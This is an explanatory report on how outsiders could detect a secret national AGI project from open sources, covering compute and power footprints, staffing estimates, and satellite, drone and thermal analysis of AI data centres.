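# Open-source indicators that could reveal a secret national AGI project

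## What is a secret national AGI project, and what could outsiders learn about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A state has a national AGI project if it runs, funds or directs an effort to build AGI, either in its own facilities or inside companies. The project is secret if the state hides it from its own public, other governments, or both.

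People have openly discussed the idea of a national AGI project for some time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might set up and protect one, cites a call for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The report draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives who design and build data centres, and warns that a national AGI project would be hard to set up and secure. Such a project need not be secret, and a government could announce one but still conceal where the work happens or how far it has got.

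### AGI, training runs and data centres

There is no settled definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes measuring it with the cognitive tests psychologists use on people, which give a score from 0% to 100%. Others use the term more loosely. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally believed the company had reached AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and concluded that the term had turned into marketing. Not everyone accepted the milestone, as the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) shows.

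This loose vocabulary makes official labels poor evidence for outsiders. A ministry could pursue AGI under a dull name or give routine work a grand one. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the title "Super intelligence" for a web page about research, testing, guidelines and standards (NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), revised in September 2026). Outsiders do better to look for the physical resources a project would need. With present methods, that mostly means compute, which is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips or the amount of it that someone uses.

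An AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those numbers as the model works through data, and one complete training process is called a training run. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Later stages refine the model for particular kinds of work. According to Fried, OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run up to that point, using more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) at one site in Texas. The same kind of chip also runs the trained model for users, a process called inference.

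A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of networked computers. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that maps the largest AI sites from public records and images. It counts buildings as a single AI data centre if they are near each other (within about 10 kilometres, as a rule of thumb), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. Its definition covers sites where companies experiment on, train or deploy models, without distinguishing between those uses.

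Analysts measure the size of a site by its compute and its electricity use. Chips differ in performance, so analysts express compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. IT power is the electricity the computers draw. Facility power also includes cooling, power losses and lighting, which Epoch AI estimates add 20–50%. A site with less power can have more compute. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and about 1.1 million. So someone who knew a site's exact electricity supply would still have to estimate the compute of its chips.

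### What a state could hide

A state with such a project would have up to three things to hide: that the project exists, what a visible facility is for, and how capable the models are. Each needs a different kind of concealment, and outsiders may discover one but not another.

To hide the project's existence, officials keep it out of published budgets, organisation charts, speeches and contracts, so that nobody outside thinks to ask about it. They do not necessarily have to hide its buildings, which would be harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large-scale AI development needs substantial hardware, often in large clusters, which makes compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But this kind of monitoring detects data centres in general, and the world has many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*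 (2025), a survey of ways to check whether states keep their promises about AI, cites an estimate of about 500 with more than 10 MW of capacity.

To hide a facility's purpose rather than its existence, the state needs a cover, meaning a believable innocent purpose for a site that people can see. Data centres suit this because a commercial cloud site and a secret training site may have the same halls, chips and cooling equipment. The commercial site may itself train large models, so the innocent explanation is often true of similar sites. Ordinary business secrecy also helps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's acknowledgement that even a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it or how much, since AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under deals that are sometimes secret. The cover is better still if the state works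 inside a private laboratory, because the laboratory's commercial business is real.

Capability is the hardest of the three for an outsider to judge. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove much to anyone else. Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's Astra amounted to AGI even after its release, and outsiders cannot test a secret model at all. The size of a training run is only a rough guide to capability, because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same chips, and one that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger model can come close to that model's level with far less compute.

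*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, suggests that open information might reveal forbidden use of AI through its economic, scientific or military effects. But these effects appear only after a government has started using a model. An observer would also have to rule out that the government had bought a commercial model before inferring a secret project.

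Suppose a construction firm loses a bid for a defence ministry contract and sues. The court publishes its judgment, which describes the contract as part of "the national general intelligence programme", approved by the cabinet two years earlier with a budget of several billion. Outsiders can no longer reasonably doubt that the programme exists. But the judge has blacked out the address, so they can't tell which of the country's six large data centres, if any, belong to the programme. They also can't tell from the budget whether the programme's models lead the world or are worse than a chatbot that anyone can download.

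For public accountability, the most important thing outsiders can learn is that a programme exists. A legislature can refuse money, summon ministers and set conditions only if its members have heard of the programme. Courts need someone to bring a case, and people do not sue over an activity they know nothing about. Reporters who request records have to be able to describe them. Some governments brief a few legislators in confidence, which helps, but those legislators usually cannot tell their colleagues or voters what they have learned. Once the public knows that a programme exists, legislators and reporters can ask about its purpose and progress, even if the answers are slow and partial.

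### Open sources, classified collection and leaks

An open-source indicator is a piece of lawfully available information that is evidence for or against a hidden activity. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, defines open source information as anything that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access.

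The Protocol limits each of those verbs. Observing includes reading websites that require registration, if anyone may register. Purchasing includes paid databases and, by the same logic, commercial satellite images, but not services sold only to the police or to licensed investigators. Requesting means applying to a state body under freedom-of-information law, where the body must treat every applicant alike. It does not include persuading a private person to hand something over.

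Intelligence agencies can go much further by intercepting communications, breaking into networks, recruiting spies and planting sensors, and they classify the results. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods that eight proposals for international AI agreements would use to find hidden computing capacity. Six include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring of power consumption, two include cyber or signals intelligence, and one includes geophysical sensing, which picks up physical disturbances such as vibrations in the ground.

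A newspaper or a university can use only part of that list, usually in a weaker form. Anyone can buy satellite images and read the figures a grid operator publishes, but an intelligence agency can also task its own satellites and may have an instrument on the power line. Open and classified work share many methods and differ mainly in who has access.

Treaty inspectors would have another kind of access, with the consent of the state concerned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes news reports and social media posts as especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Journalists have no right to inspect such sites, which limits how much one should expect of outsiders.

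Leaks by insiders are harder to classify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* groups spies, whistleblowers and unintentional leaks together as human intelligence, which is reasonable for a government that hopes to collect from all of them. But they differ in how much reaches the public. A spy reports to a foreign government, which may say nothing for years, while a whistleblower may go to a newspaper. A leaked file may appear on the internet, where the Protocol treats it as technically open but warns that legal and ethical limits may restrict its use.

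While the Protocol was still in preparation, Koenig, who directed the Berkeley centre, used a stricter definition that excludes anything obtained illegally or through legal process. The stricter definition is more useful for secret state programmes because it separates projects that outsiders could have found on their own from those revealed by insiders. Only the first kind is evidence that open-source indicators work. Many real cases will be mixed. If an insider names a site and researchers then use images to confirm that it has a large data centre, the discovery still came from the leak.

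### Who does the open work

Research institutes such as Epoch AI compile data on AI sites from satellite images, building permits and other local documents, and publish the results for anyone to use.

Arms-control analysts approach the problem with habits they formed studying nuclear weapons. Hans Kristensen, who estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, works from budget documents, treaty disclosures, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, according to a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. His organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, has since applied the same kind of image analysis to AI sites in its study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

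Trade-data investigators use customs declarations, shipping records, company registers and sales records to work out who bought controlled goods such as AI chips. Reporters also search public records, and they bring the institutes' findings to a wider audience. They cultivate insiders much more than the other three groups do, so a news story about a hidden programme will often rely on both open evidence and leaks.

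Commercial analysts do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies its own satellite-based model of data centres. So far, most of this effort has focused on companies that announce their sites or do little to conceal them. As a result, researchers have had much more practice at analysing known data centres than at finding ones that a government wants to hide.

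## How large a physical footprint would the project leave?

The footprint depends mostly on how much compute the project needs, which determines the number of chips. The number of chips then determines the electricity supply, the size of the buildings and most of the cost. Each step is a multiplication that a reader can check, although some inputs are rough.

### From training compute to chips

Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. To find how many chips a run needs, divide its total FLOP by the work one chip does while the run lasts:

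Chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or other chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pre-training. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in eight-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier developers use for training. Developers who use 16-bit arithmetic get half that speed, so they need twice as many chips.

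With eight-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need about 217,000. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of that size takes at least 200,000 chips and probably more.

Older models needed far fewer chips. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100 by You's estimate, so roughly 8,000 H100s could do the same job in the same time.

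### From chips to electricity, buildings and money

A project with 100,000 H100s would need 12,500 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. Nvidia lists each server's maximum power as 10.2 kilowatts (kW), which covers the chips, processors, memory and fans, so together the servers would draw up to 127.5 megawatts (MW).

Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other computing equipment, which brings IT power to about 145 MW. To estimate facility power, it multiplies this by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for most other operators. The whole site would therefore draw about 174 to 203 MW at its peak. A gigawatt (1,000 MW) is enough for around a million American homes, so the site would use as much electricity as nearly 200,000 homes.

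Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate the project would cost about $5.5 billion, of which $3.8 billion would go to servers and networking and $1.7 billion to the building, land and utility works.

The same steps give the footprint of a cluster a tenth of the size, and, worked backwards, of a site that draws a full gigawatt:

| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 GW site filled with H100s |
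|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 490,000–570,000 |
| Servers | 1,250 | 12,500 | 61,000–72,000 |
| Server power | 12.75 MW | 127.5 MW | 627–731 MW |
| IT power | 14.5 MW | 145 MW | 714–833 MW |
| Facility power | 17–20 MW | 174–203 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Capital cost | $0.55 billion | $5.5 billion | $27–32 billion |

The smallest of these could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in under three months, yet it would be one of several hundred data centres in the world with more than 10 MW, so its size alone would not make it stand out. The middle one would fill between one and two buildings like those at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, where Epoch AI estimates 147 MW of facility power per building. The largest would be a construction project on the scale of a power station. Companies took between 1 and 3.6 years to bring such sites from the start of construction to a gigawatt,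 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

These results may be off by as much as a third. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how far states can build their own frontier AI, gives lower figures of $3–5 billion and roughly 130–180 MW of grid supply for a 100,000-GPU cluster. The servers alone would draw about 130 MW, the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's earlier rate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, from late 2025, gives about $5.6 billion, almost the same as its newer rate does.

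The choice of chip affects power demand more. The H100 is an old design by 2026, and newer chips do more work per watt. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimated for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 127 MW of IT power. At the ratio for Colossus 2, they would need 86 MW. A state that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips would need more electricity for the same compute, because its chips would be less efficient.

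### What frontier developers use

The best public figure for a frontier run in 2026 comes from Astra, which used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later work. By Nvidia's specifications, one Grace Blackwell chip does about as much eight-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. Astra's run therefore used more than 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the 100,000-chip project above would have had less than half its compute. Power needs do not rise in proportion to compute. Each Blackwell chip draws about 1.2 kW, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and other IT equipment, so 100,000 chips need about 209 MW of IT power.

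China has at least one known site close to the size of the worked example. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 range from 1.1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have between 77,000 and 105,000.

The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing power. Before it starts, researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from stock-market filings and priced the final runs with the formula above, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs accounted for 22.6%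 of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI's total was $5 billion in 2024 and the other two spent $141 million and $216 million, so the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes. The percentages are uncertain, though, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if one family of video models is excluded.

A final run on 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours. If a secret project's chip-hours divide in the same way as spending, and it experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI did, it needs the equivalent of about 257,000 chips running all year. At MiniMax's ratio it needs about 109,000, so a single 100,000-chip site is almost enough, with three months for the final run and nine for everything else.

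A company also needs compute for its customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. OpenAI's total capacity tripled each year, from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A government with no customers would have needed something like half of that, or about 1 GW, to match OpenAI's research in 2025.

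A secret project would still need some chips for inference. In the later stages of training, the developer repeatedly runs the model and scores its answers, and a state that had built AGI would presumably want to use it. But officials could start with a few hundred users and add chips later, whereas a company with a billion users has to have the chips ready.

### How many people it would take

Headcount is harder to estimate than hardware, because developers publish little about the size of their research teams. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, but that includes sales and legal staff, whom a secret project could mostly do without.

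Smaller developers give a better idea of the lower end of the staffing range. Epoch AI found staff costs of $48 million at MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025 and $72 million at Z.ai for the first six. If the average employee cost $200,000 a year, including shares, that is about 320 people at MiniMax and 720 at Z.ai. Both companies trained capable models with far less compute than OpenAI. A state project near the frontier would probably need somewhere between several hundred and a few thousand researchers and engineers, though this is a judgement based on company totals and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

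The number may also fall as AI does more of the work. Fried reported that OpenAI described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training.

Building the site takes many more people for a shorter time. Of the $5.5 billion in the worked example, $1.7 billion pays for the building, land and utility works. If a third of that went on labour at $100,000 per worker per year, construction would take almost 6,000 person-years. All of those workers would know the building existed, though few would need to know what it was for.

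### Why the minimum is uncertain

Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached it with Astra, Astra's run sets an upper limit on the compute needed for the final training run, and a later developer could probably use less. If he is wrong, the requirement could be larger than any run so far. It could also be much smaller if there is a better, undiscovered method.

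The compute needed for any given ability falls as developers improve their algorithms. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's programme as a whole did not shrink, since its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

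Developers who follow the leaders can also use less compute on experiments. They read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, train on the outputs of stronger models, or learn that something is possible and stop trying alternatives. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers would therefore use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

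A government willing to be slightly behind may not need a training run. Companies publish the weights of many good models for anyone to download, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months. A government could run models as capable as last year's best on a modest number of servers, and outsiders would see almost nothing.

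Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A project trying to stay at the frontier with a cluster just large enough for one year's leading model would have a fifth of the compute needed for the next year's, unless it trained for longer. Chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, which offsets some of the growth, but the cost of training still rises about 3.5 times a year. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest training run two years later to use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend held. That would take about 2 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency, and somewhat less with newer chips.

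The footprint depends on the government's goal. The strongest reason for secrecy is to get ahead of everyone else, and that goal requires the most hardware. But a government might also hide a modest project, for instance because it had bought chips in breach of another country's export controls.

A state can also split the project across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. The 100,000-chip project would then occupy 20 sites of about 9 to 10 MW each. It would still need the same number of chips and the same total electricity, and the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. Experiments are easier to spread out because many of them fit on a small cluster.

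### The older view that AGI might need little hardware

Before developers began to train at this scale, it was reasonable to think that a decisive project might leave almost no physical trace. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the AI route was hard to assess. He thought it might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and that a lone hacker could not be ruled out.

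Bostrom expected AI research to be harder to monitor than some other routes to superhuman intelligence. Whole brain emulation, which would copy the structure of a human brain into software, needs laboratories and special equipment, whereas an AI researcher might need only a personal computer. He thought researchers would be easier to find than their computers, since most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in AGI leave a visible trail.

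That was a reasonable view of the field at the time. In 2012 the image-recognition system AlexNet, which persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, trained in about a week on two gaming graphics cards. Developers then found that models kept improving as they added compute and data, so they spent more on both. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

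Bostrom's possibility remains open, because the growth in hardware shows how today's developers get results but doesn't rule out a method that needs less compute. Customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and 100,000 is less than 1% of that. If a secret team found a method that cut the compute for a given ability a hundredfold, a run that now takes 100,000 H100s would take 1,000. Those would fit in 125 servers and draw about 2 MW, so a government could put them in a data centre it already owns.

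## What can satellite and aerial images show?

A data centre big enough for frontier training is visible from space, and anyone can buy satellite images of it. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell them for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on location and level of detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Google Earth and the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide others for free. Most of these images record reflected sunlight, so they look like ordinary photographs taken from above. Analysts can use them to describe a known data centre in some detail, but finding an unreported one is much harder.

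### How analysts recognise a data centre

From above, a data hall is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and it can easily pass for a warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features in combination set AI data centres apart:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment to remove it usually stands outside, on the roof or around the building. It looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top.
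- **Backup generators.** These usually burn diesel and take over if the main supply fails. They look like a row of plain boxes along the side of the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

Trucks and loading bays around a building's edges suggest a warehouse rather than a data center. The Federation of American Scientists warns that designs vary between companies and countries, so these features are only guidelines.

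How much an analyst can see depends on the resolution, which is the length of ground that one pixel covers.

| What the analyst wants to see | Resolution needed |
|---|---|
| Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs | 10 m (free Sentinel-2 images) |
| Data halls, generators, substations, cooling towers | 50 cm or finer |
| Separate fans on air-cooled chillers | Finer than 30 cm |

In a satellite image with 10-metre pixels, a site of 100,000 square metres covers 1,000 pixels, which is enough to follow construction. A 10 MW data centre can fit in about 2,000 square metres, or 20 pixels. In an image with 50 cm pixels, a large cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is 11 pixels wide, but a chiller fan 90 cm across is less than two pixels wide.

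A series of images shows builders clearing the land, laying foundations, putting up a steel frame, adding the roof and walls, and then installing the cooling and electrical equipment. Pictures of the foundations can be especially useful because they may show where the rows of server racks will stand, which the roof later hides. Analysts can often buy these pictures years later because sellers make old images more readily available than new ones.

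Analysts also look for signs that a finished building is in use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured ghost images around the fans. The ghost images appear because a satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these images, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings are running.

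### From cooling fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of how much electricity the computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

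Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the multiplier that accounts for a site's overheads, normally 1.2 for a company like Google.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a good test of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those details the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, each "ton" of cooling takes three gallons per minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat:

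144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only how much heat the towers could remove. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each of the site's three buildings at about 79 MW. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.2, the highest overhead that the formulas would normally allow for Google, gives 175 MW, more than twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that run hotter. Either way, someone who had only the picture would have greatly overestimated the IT power inside.

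The specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so if the estimate is 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar sites.

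An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over a coil. Cooling towers remove far more heat by evaporating water, so the model had assigned too much capacity to each fan. The mistake was noticeable because the estimate was so high, but an error of only 50% might have looked plausible.

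Analysts can reduce these errors by combining sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity, which a secret project would not publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

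Estimating a site's compute from its power requires a guess about its chips. Epoch AI usually bases this guess on the site's owner and opening date, since it tracks which companies have bought which chips. An analyst who doesn't know the owner can't do this. For example, 100 MW of IT power would supply about 48,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Horinger, but about 118,000 at that of Colossus 2. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range runs from about 34,000 to 165,000.

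### Checking a site that people already know about

Images are very good for checking public claims about a construction project. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW AI site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free images from May 2024 to November 2025.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and in late August the eastern end was still bare. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, its announcement was at least four months early.

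The company had also promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. The Federation of American Scientists found this much more realistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build.

The same images show how hard it would have been to discover the project if Khazna had not announced what it was building there. The earliest, taken on 3 May 2024, more than five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units near a housing development. The yards and units could have belonged to almost any building project.

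### Finding a site that nobody has mentioned

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from sources such as company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, rather than from an image. For example, it first heard of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. It then searched satellite images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site it had already studied in Indiana.

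A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This is the closest Epoch AI's work comes to discovering sites from images alone, although the researchers were already searching a place known for data centres.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. When it launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the 13 American sites it covered held about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported about 27% for July 2026, with more than 60 sites, including three in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in mid-September. By 3 December the estimate was 46% across 96 sites, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

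Outsiders can map a great deal of the world's AI hardware in about a year. The remaining 54% is mostly compute that Epoch AI has not yet studied, and there is no reason to think that much of it is secret. Epoch AI generally starts with the largest sites and leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also expects to miss obscure sites, and many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could not stand out in an estimate whose interval is 49 percentage points wide.

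Finding a hidden site from images alone would require searching whole regions. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so even at $15 per square kilometre, a single set of images would cost more than $140 million. It would be more sensible to look for newly cleared land in the free Sentinel-2 images and buy detailed pictures of the best candidates, but most of the candidates would turn out to be factories, warehouses and housing.

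Software could help identify data centres in satellite images. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that tries to tell them from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The perfect score above 10 MW is encouraging, but its value depends on the number of sites. A program that misses 14% of large data centres would still find all of them about one time in 20 if there were 20 sites, as would a program that misses 3% if there were 100. The test also had to use sites that people had already identified, so that the program's answers could be checked, and none of those sites is known to have been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis and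 assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the facility.

A search would also need a low rate of false alarms. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would then have to examine 500 buildings that aren't data centres, along with perhaps one secret data centre. The program would also correctly flag hundreds of ordinary commercial data centres.

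The reason for the threshold is that small data centres need the same cooling equipment as other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten worked through three sizes:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents**, about 10 MW, need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Such equipment would look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
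- **1,000 H100-equivalents** can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100-equivalents** fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

A state might avoid detection by splitting its training across, say, twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. No one has shown that images can reliably identify sites this small, though each would still need much more cooling than a supermarket's chiller plant could supply.

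### A test in China

Most of Epoch AI's experience comes from the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a harder case. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones, where villages had been demolished to make room for data centres.

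All three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their total. Using the cooling model, they estimated that the four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones had 286 MW of IT power in total. The images showed vapour or moving fans at three of the four.

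Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* distinguishes likely AI buildings from ordinary ones of the same shape. It reports that workers began clearing land in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Two more were running by August 2026.

The compute estimate depended much more on documents. Huawei's documentation indicated that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Epoch AI combined the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's chip sales, assumed that chips go into use four months after their sale, and took each chip's performance from Huawei's disclosures. It also reduced the buildings' capacity from 286 MW to about 217 MW because about 76% of racks in the area were reportedly in use. It estimated that the three running buildings had about 113,000 Huawei chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000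 to 141,000.

Horinger is therefore a good test of measuring a Chinese site but a poor test of finding a secret one, because the land clearing began after an official ceremony and a local government announced the completion of the fourth building. Cottier and Bye also searched broadly for Chinese AI data centres across the major hubs, and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A government could avoid such a search by building elsewhere, but would give up the hubs' power and network connections.

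### Aircraft, drones and heat

Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses drone images for its estimate, and photographs from a commissioned flight revealed unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's earlier site in Memphis. But a government can refuse aircraft access to its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Outsiders could use aircraft and drones fairly easily in an open country, but hardly at all above a guarded site in a closed one.

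Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they can show whether equipment is working. Ordinary images show this poorly, because a finished data centre looks much the same whether it is full of running chips or empty.

SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a 50 MW building with a reported start date of October 2025. Its rooftop cooling units were in place, but thermal images from a drone survey showed that they were uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the reasoning is sound because servers on that scale must release their heat somewhere.

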